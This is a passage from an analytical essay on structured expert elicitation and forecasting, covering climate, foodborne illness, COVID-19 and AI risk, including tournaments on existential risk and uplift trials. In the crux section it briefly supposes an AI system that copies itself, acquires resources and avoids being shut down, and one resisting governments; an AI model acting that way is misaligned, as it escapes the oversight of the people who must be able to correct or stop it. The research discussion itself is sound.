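The experts' reasons may remain useful longer than their figures. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of elicitation to identify the sources of uncertainty. For this century, the main ones were surface melting in Greenland and, in Antarctica, how well floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. Researchers can measure both and revise the relevant part of the forecast as they learn more. *Scalable Delphi* describes language models answering the 2019 questions again with newer observations.

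### Where foodborne illness comes from

Many infections that people catch from food also spread through water, soil, animals or other people. To estimate how much disease food causes worldwide, the World Health Organization (WHO) needed to know what share of each infection's cases came from food, but most countries had no data on this.

A team led by Tine Hald used Cooke's model to estimate the shares for 18 infectious diseases and lead poisoning in 14 regions, or 266 combinations of hazard and region. According to a companion paper by Aspinall and colleagues (2016), 72 experts served on 134 panels averaging 13 members, so each expert sat on about 24 panels on average. Facilitators working in five languages asked the experts calibration questions by telephone, and the experts then gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each route of transmission.

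The organisers asked experts between 10 and 15 calibration questions about quantities in their field that had already been measured, then used the resulting scores to weight their answers on panels for different regions. An expert's weight for a region with almost no records therefore depended on how well she estimated quantities that had been recorded. If she knew western Europe's infections well but central Africa's poorly, her score might not reflect the difference.

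Most experts were less well calibrated than those in other studies that used Cooke's model. Aspinall and colleagues attributed this to the constraints of such a large remote exercise. Weighting the experts equally raised calibration to an acceptable level but produced wide distributions. Weighting them by performance produced narrower distributions without losing much calibration.

Martyn Kirk and colleagues then applied the experts' shares to WHO's figures for 22 diseases. They estimated 2 billion cases in 2010, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.9 billion. The experts' answers implied that food caused about 580 million of these, or 29%, with a range of 23 to 36%. The number of cases was thus at least as uncertain as food's share of them. But the range for the share is narrow partly because errors on individual diseases can cancel out. If experts who overrated food for one disease tended to overrate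 it for the others too, the range should be wider.

WHO began work on new estimates in 2021 and again recruited experts for a structured elicitation of the shares. In the United States, Elizabeth Beshearse and colleagues published a similar study in 2021 that also used Cooke's model and involved several of the same researchers. Agreement between such studies would give some reassurance about the procedure but little evidence about the infections. That evidence has to come from tracing cases to their source, for example by comparing the genes of bacteria from patients with those of bacteria from food, water and animals. A few tracing studies in regions where the experts disagreed most would both test the elicitation and improve it.

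WHO presented the experts' estimated shares as the best available guidance for deciding where to spend money on prevention. The shares are more convincing as guidance than as measurements. A health ministry comparing food inspection with water treatment has to assume how much disease comes from food and how much from water, and a documented estimate with ranges is easier to challenge than the ministry's own guess.

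### COVID-19 forecasts in 2020

Researchers could quickly check predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic, unlike those in the other cases. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge University asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of the year. Everyone gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

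| Group | Share of 75% ranges that contained the true answer |
|---|---|
| Experts | 44% |
| Members of the public | 12% |
| Members of the public who scored well on a numeracy test | 16% |

The experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the public's, and being good with numbers explained little of the difference. But the experts were still badly overconfident, and most of their estimates were too low. The median expert expected about 30,000 deaths in the UK, and about 75,000 people died.

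The survey asked 140 experts four questions, but one unexpectedly large second wave could make several predictions too low at once, so their answers are weaker evidence than that many independent predictions would be. The experts also had no training or discussion, and nobody challenged narrow ranges. The survey therefore shows how overconfident experts are without an elicitation protocol, but not how much a protocol would have reduced their overconfidence.

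Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020, when few forecasts from computer models were available. They averaged the specialists' distributions with equal weights. The average was seldom the best forecast on any given question, but it was more consistently accurate than any one specialist. This was an advantage because nobody could have known in February which specialists to trust.

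Once data on Covid-19 had accumulated, Nikos Bosse and colleagues compared human judgment with statistical models for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in Germany and Poland. They combined forecasts from researchers and volunteers. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score for cases was 11% lower than that of the combined models, although the crowd was overconfident. For deaths, its error score was 26% higher.

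A likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate. New cases depend more on whether people stay at home and the government closes schools, and a person who reads the news can account for these changes before they appear in the data.

### How far AI questions meet the same conditions

Morgan warns that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it. He trusts expert predictions most when the answers depend on empirical science and well-tested models, and less the more they depend on how people and societies behave. The four cases fit this pattern fairly well. Questions about AI fall at both ends of his scale.

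| Question | What people can measure | Shared model | Test questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Temperatures, past climates, clouds | Physics of the climate | Possible, but not used in the interviews |
| Ice sheets | Ice loss, every year | Ice physics, disputed for rapid collapse | Yes |
| Foodborne illness | Some infections, in some countries | Little for dividing illness between routes | Yes, mostly from better-measured subjects |
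| COVID-19 | Cases and deaths, every day | Epidemic models, which depend on behaviour | Yes, within weeks |
| AI scores on benchmarks | The scores themselves | Trends in past scores | Yes, within months |
| Harm from AI misuse | Some reported attacks and losses | None that is widely accepted | Only on related subjects |
| AI catastrophe | Nothing directly | None | Only on distant subjects |

Benchmark scores meet the conditions about as well as COVID-19 cases did, because experts can see past figures, make a forecast and soon learn whether it was right. AI experts also share the COVID-19 forecasters' main weakness, which is that their forecasts have tended to be too low when the quantity was growing fast. An organiser should therefore ask AI experts specifically how progress could turn out much faster than their upper limit, as Morgan's interviewers would.

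The WHO study is a better model for studying AI misuse than the climate interviews. Its analysts started from an estimate of all cases and asked experts only what share came from food. An AI study could start from reported cybercrime losses and ask experts what share of them criminals could not have caused without AI. The experts would not have to guess the size of the whole problem, though they would still need to imagine a world without AI. Investigators could check the experts' answers by examining a random sample of attacks in detail, much as laboratories can trace infections.

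Questions about AI catastrophe meet the fewest of these conditions, and the ice-sheet elicitations show the minimum an organiser should do about it. Much of the dispute over extreme sea-level rise concerned one mechanism, the collapse of ice cliffs, which glaciologists could then study. Experts who give a high chance of an AI catastrophe should also say which mechanisms account for it and how much each contributes. If later tests showed that one mechanism was unlikely, everyone would know how far to lower the estimate. A regulator could also follow the IPCC and publish such estimates separately from those based on measurements, so that planners can take extreme outcomes into account without mistaking the estimates for well-tested forecasts.

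## Finding calibration questions for AI

No published elicitation of human experts on AI risk appears to have used Cooke's weights, but the idea of testing AI experts on near-term questions is not new. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported AI Impacts' 2016 survey, noted that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

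It is hard to find calibration questions that resemble the target questions and resolve before the organisers need to weight the experts. The AI questions that resolve fastest are mostly about what models can do, while the answers to questions about harm also depend on how people use the models.

The closest attempt, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), used language models as the experts. The models assigned probabilities to the answers of multiple-choice exam questions. Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the models' weights and the rest to test them. On the harder of two exams, a panel of seven models of uneven quality got 87.8% right with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights, though the best model scored 88.0% alone. The weights favoured better performers much less strongly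 than Cooke's do. A model that typically gave the right answer an 80% probability got only twice the weight of one that typically gave it 40%. Unlike the organisers of an AI risk panel, Zheng and Zhang had plenty of questions, and their test questions came from the same exam as the ones that set the weights.

### Benchmarks, incidents, computing power and adoption

Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to find, but they can go out of date before experts finish answering. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the research group METR. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and that the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before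 the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Anyone who answered after that had most of the answer, and a panellist who worked at Anthropic might have known it sooner.

Benchmarks and other measures also change before forecasts are scored. Epoch AI found several such problems when it scored the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. A July update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests put the model behind the starting score closer to 19%. The survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, which could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

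Incident counts are closer to harm, but they can rise because journalists are paying more attention, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Estimates of the computing power used to train the largest models follow a clearer trend, but companies rarely publish the figures, so the answer experts are scored against is itself an estimate. And an expert who predicts chip purchases well may know nothing about criminals. Adoption surveys measure human behaviour, but mostly that of law-abiding companies, which may take up new tools faster or more slowly than criminals do.

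### The 2022 tournament

The largest resolved record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
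|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower progress, but the specialists were less surprised. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If together they carry only as much information as one independent question, the ratio falls to about three.

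Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

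Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An organiser who set weights using only the AI questions would therefore have favoured the specialists, while one who used all 38 would have weighted the groups equally. The AI questions are more relevant to a panel on AI, but four related results are too few to show which group deserves more weight.

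Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A calibration question that can be answered by extending a trend is a weak test of an expert's judgment.

An earlier experiment suggests that forecasters can learn from their errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

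### The laboratory trial

A trial in the summer of 2025 provided a rare test of forecasts about uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model making a virus. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use language models as well. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

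Before the results were known, 77 forecasters had predicted these success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the medians:

| Group | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
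| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the differences weren't statistically significant with groups this small. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

Part of the forecasters' error came from underestimating how hard the work would be without AI. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Applying that multiplier to the true internet-only rate gives about 15%, so knowing that rate would have removed more than half of the error.

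The ranking of the groups also depends on what the organisers score. Risk models often need the uplift, and the virologists' medians imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all five of the trial's tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the core sequence, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists may have been best at predicting uplift and worst at predicting success, but the trial was too small to tell.

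### Errors in both directions

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. This may be because a benchmark tests the model alone, while uplift also depends on the person using it. Novices in the trial struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

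But language models may help more with computer work than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models did much better than those with only the internet, and beat experts on several tests. Hacking is also computer work, so the disappointing laboratory result may be a poor guide to uplift for cybercriminals.

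The AI Digest survey shows that real-world effects can exceed forecasts too:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
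| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. On average, their ranges contained the result about 77% of the time, close to the target of 80%. That is encouraging, but only about a third of the answers included a usable range, and the people who volunteered one may be better calibrated than the rest.

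Reviews of forecasts published in 2026 are similarly mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the LEAP panel had predicted. The score reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-written solution to one of those problems in September 2026. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra found, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on most of the 2025 benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace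 in AI 2027, their scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

An analyst therefore can't correct a panel by raising or lowering all its estimates. A good record of predicting benchmark results is also weak evidence that someone can predict uplift, so a panel on harm needs calibration questions about human behaviour as well.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

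Near-term questions would be more valuable if accuracy on them showed whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With all 169 participants, a correlation above about 0.15 would normally have been significant, so a strong relationship is unlikely. A weak one could have gone unnoticed, because the 38 short-run questions measured accuracy imperfectly.

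Parry and colleagues compared medians instead of reporting a correlation. They asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% for all 77 forecasters and 0.18% for the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately. This difference is small compared with the spread within the accurate group, where the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Ten of those 15 were superforecasters, who also gave lower risks than specialists in the tournament, so the group's lower median may reflect its share of superforecasters more than its accuracy on the trial.

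In the AI Digest survey, too, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so the benchmarks don't favour either view. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, the group's good benchmark forecasts support its median date of 2030.

In these results, accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of opinions, so performance weights would not have moved the group's estimate consistently up or down. But they would have concentrated influence on fewer people, which makes the estimate less stable. Equal weights are therefore the safer choice for catastrophes decades away, although the results do not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasts. For harm in the next year or two, performance weights are more promising because the calibration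 questions can be much closer to the target.

More evidence will come when the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The LEAP organisers also plan to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

### A sample set

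Suppose a panel meets in January 2027 to estimate the harm that criminals will do with AI in 2028, mainly through cyberattacks. The experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity below. Dates that depend on a publisher are approximate.

| Quantity | Source and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | FBI annual internet crime report, April 2027 | Includes much crime that doesn't involve AI |
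| Median number of days before a company notices an intrusion, 2026 | Mandiant's annual M-Trends report, April 2027 | Covers only cases that Mandiant investigated |
| Share of ransomware victims who pay, first quarter of 2027 | Coveware quarterly report, May 2027 | Covers one firm's clients |
| Software flaws added to the US government's list of those attackers are exploiting, February–June 2027 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, July 1, 2027 | Depends partly on the agency's staffing |
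| Highest CyberGym score for a model anyone can download | Published test results, June 30, 2027 | Developers may not test or report their models |
| Longest software task a model completes with 80% reliability | METR, June 30, 2027 | METR may not have long enough tasks |
| Computing power used for the largest known training run | Epoch AI's database, June 30, 2027 | The answer is an estimate |
| Share of US businesses using AI | Census Bureau survey, last results before July 2027 | Criminals may adopt AI at a different pace |
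| New reports in the AI Incident Database, February–June 2027 | The database, July 31, 2027 | Depends on press coverage and editors' time |
| Share of novices with language models who complete the core tasks in a repeat of the laboratory trial | The trial's organisers, when it ends | Nobody may run one in time, and a few successes decide the answer |

The set has only two benchmarks because related questions add little, as Calleo showed with terrorist attacks. The CyberGym, METR and computing-power questions all depend on the overall pace of AI progress. If the surprises on those three have a correlation of 0.6, they are worth about 1.4 independent questions by the formula given earlier for averaging experts. The full set of ten would then be worth at most 8.4 independent questions, well below the 15 that Hanea and colleagues recommend. Organisers could add questions about fraud, which many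 countries measure.

Only the last question is about biology, so a panel on biological weapons would need its own set. Public statistics on that subject are scarce, but organisers can ask research teams to share results before publication, as the trial's team did with the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecaster expected 7% of the group with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026. When forecasters imagined success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Organisers could likewise ask experts how plausible answers to a proposed question would change their estimates of harm, and look for a better question if none would.

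Before the panel meets, the organisers should write down what they will do if a data source stops publishing or changes its method. They should also add an imaginary expert whose forecasts extend past trends, with ranges based on how far such projections have missed before. If that expert outscores most of the panel, either the questions were too easy to predict from past data or the panel's judgment added little to that data.

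Most of the answers would arrive by the end of July 2027, six months after the panel met. A decision-maker who can't wait could use the equally weighted estimates in January and receive the performance-weighted ones in August. The organisers would have to set the weighting rule in January, so that nobody could choose it after seeing which experts it favoured.

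## Handling disagreement that persists

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who think one very unlikely, and had them argue for two to four months. Both times, the two groups still disagreed widely at the end. Organisers of AI elicitations should therefore decide in advance how they will report a divided panel.

### The persuasion tournament

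The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other threats. It had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other.
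4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone gave final forecasts.

Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales. For dates after 2030, such as 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more the closer they came. If everyone else is trying to work out the truth, a good way to predict their answers is to work it out too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring because feedback on such questions comes too slowly for ordinary scoring.

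A participant can score well by knowing how a group thinks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, though they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

| Group | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
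| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 3% | 0.24% |

The people who best predicted others' answers (those with the highest reciprocal scores) also gave lower estimates of risk. That would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scores measured skill at long-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they do, and the last row represents only five people. Near-term accuracy can't settle the dispute either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that it wasn't correlated with views on long-run risk.

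In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on that announcement. One was on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and often waited more than a week for a reply. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Given these complaints, closer contact might work better.

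### Eight weeks of organised argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The institute released the report in March 2024.

The 22 participants formed two equal camps. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected this camp to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

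The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. During the calls, each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on the dangers of AI and could question specialists in three seminars. The concerned participants had no equivalent reading, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could be.

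| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned camp's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, which they could have read about without joining the project. Among the sceptics, the median rose but the mean fell, so whether they became more or less worried depends on which average is used.

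### Looking for a question that would change minds

The project also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them, estimating how likely each event was by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

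One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

That result need not be a failure, because arithmetic limits how far any crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement. As with the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, an expert's current estimate should equal the average of her estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If both sides assign the same probability to a "yes", they should expect the gap to stay the same on average, provided the concerned expert remains the more worried one after either answer. A crux can be expected to bring them closer only if they also disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

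In an invented example, two experts disagree sharply about the answer to a yes-or-no crux question. The concerned expert gives "yes" a 60% chance. She would put the risk at 30% after a "yes" and 17.5% after a "no", so her current estimate is 25%. The sceptic gives "yes" a 20% chance and would put the risk at 0.4% after a "yes" and 0.025% after a "no", for a current estimate of 0.1%. An onlooker who gives "yes" a 40% chance would expect the two estimates to average 22.5% and 0.175% once the answer is known, which would shrink the gap between them by only about 10%.

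Sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. And the institute did not ask how people would react if several cruxes came true together, so the combined effect could be much larger than 5%.

The wording of some cruxes may have weakened them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant opening accounts with several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two camps may have imagined different events that would count as a "yes", one picturing an AI resisting powerful governments and the other a harmless system that met the criteria on a technicality.

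The two camps also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned camp were mostly about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Many answers that would reassure or alarm one camp would therefore barely change the other's views.

### Why the gap survives

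Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to be the main reason the disagreement persisted. In a closing survey, each camp listed its opponents' best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the opponents had written themselves. However, the organisers judged the match, and some participants still felt misunderstood. In a stricter test, sceptics would try to distinguish arguments written by other sceptics from imitations written by the concerned camp, and vice versa.

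Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high (6% against 1%). In the adversarial collaboration, both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100.

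The concerned and sceptical participants disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts were closer for a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned camp put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether disaster would come this century and whether it would be complete.

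The camps also started from different base rates. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Neither comparison is obviously right. The sceptics also thought that extinction required too many things to happen together, and the concerned camp thought the same of survival. If extinction needs five independent steps with a 50% chance each, its probability is about 3%. If survival needs five independent safeguards to hold, with a 90% chance each, the chance that at least one fails is about 41%. People can accept every judgment in one of these calculations and still reject the result because they think the calculation has the wrong structure.

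People whose estimates start this far apart can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and 20%, and agree that a new finding is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 1% and the other to 71%. The gap grows from 20 to 70 percentage points even though they interpret the evidence identically. An equally strong reassuring finding would instead move them to 0.01% and 2.4%. To move the sceptic from 0.1% to 20%, a finding would have to be about 250 times more likely if catastrophe is coming.

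The tournament also suggests that general outlook matters. People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear disasters, which would be surprising if the dispute were only about AI. Social circles may contribute too. According to a comment on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the later project, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants may have been deferring to their peers, or reasonably assuming that trusted colleagues would change their minds only for good reasons.

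Karger and colleagues favour weak incentives as the explanation for persistent disagreement. People may look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to show that they were wrong. They cite as evidence that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Weak incentives would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if these believers sincerely thought that only much more powerful AI would be dangerous and had friends who mostly agreed. Organisers could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly varying the rewards.

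Different base rates and outlooks are the best-supported explanations for the lasting disagreement, but 22 participants are too few to tell how much each contributed. The organisers also chose participants for their firm, well-argued views, and such people may be harder to persuade than the average expert.

### Newcomers change their minds more than experts

People who know less about the subject seem to change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

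Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. One had never heard the arguments. The others had:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Kestin and Soares measured familiarity rather than commitment, and one of them gave the talk whose arguments they were testing. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already in the 40–60% range. Some people may have felt pressure to give higher figures after the talk. The answers also came in broad bands, so an expert who moved from 42% to 58% would have counted as unchanged.

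Experts who don't change their views may be reasoning well, since an argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't heard it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people co-wrote imagined scenarios with AI to make distant policy risks feel closer. The results were consistent with larger changes among people with less settled attitudes, though the study didn't test this directly.

On a mixed panel, most of the change in opinion may therefore come from the people who know least, as they move toward the presenter's view. Confidence also rose at the Harvard event, most of all among people who had known only a little. Organisers should report changes separately for newcomers and specialists, so that readers don't mistake newcomers learning about the subject for specialists coming to agree.

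Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might settle disagreements that their Delphi study could not. The institute's results suggest that adversarial collaboration is more useful for finding out what a disagreement is about than for settling it.

### Should a split panel give one answer?

Suppose eleven experts on a panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other eleven put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean, the square root of 0.001 × 0.2, is about 1.4%, but nobody on the panel believes either figure.

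The argument for combining them anyway is that a decision-maker, such as a minister who must approve or reject a safety rule, can't act on two probabilities at once. If she thinks the camps are equally likely to be right, her probability is the arithmetic mean, 10%, even though no expert shares it. The organisers of a SSHAC earthquake study likewise aim for a single distribution that covers all defensible views. Giving an official two answers also lets them pick the more convenient one.

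In a 1996 article on climate policy, David Keith argued against routinely combining experts' judgments. He pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. An even split on a panel may reflect only whom the organisers invited. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the institute chose to make the camps equal in size.

Granger Morgan, Keith's co-author on the climate interviews, argued in 2014 that when experts have different ideas of how the world works, it is better to examine what each view implies for the decision than to average them. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex argued in *Nature* in 2010 that pressure for a single answer makes scientific advice look more certain than it is. He wanted advisers to set out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions behind each.

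A single figure also hides how useful more research would be. If twenty-two experts all say 10%, they might agree that the outcome depends on events nobody can foresee, in which case more research would help little. If half say 0.1% and half say 20%, a study that showed which group was right would change the estimate greatly, so it may be worth delaying a costly decision until the study is done.

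The objections to averaging are stronger when the camps disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, as they do here, than when they disagree about a measurement. These objections apply only to publishing the average by itself, so an organiser can still supply a combined figure for readers who need one, as long as readers can also see each camp's estimate and change the weight it gets.

### Trying the decision under each view

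Analysts should first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output.

| Risk estimate used | Value of the measure |
|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Geometric mean, 1.4% | $140 billion |
| Arithmetic mean, 10% | $1 trillion |
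| Concerned camp, 20% | $2 trillion |

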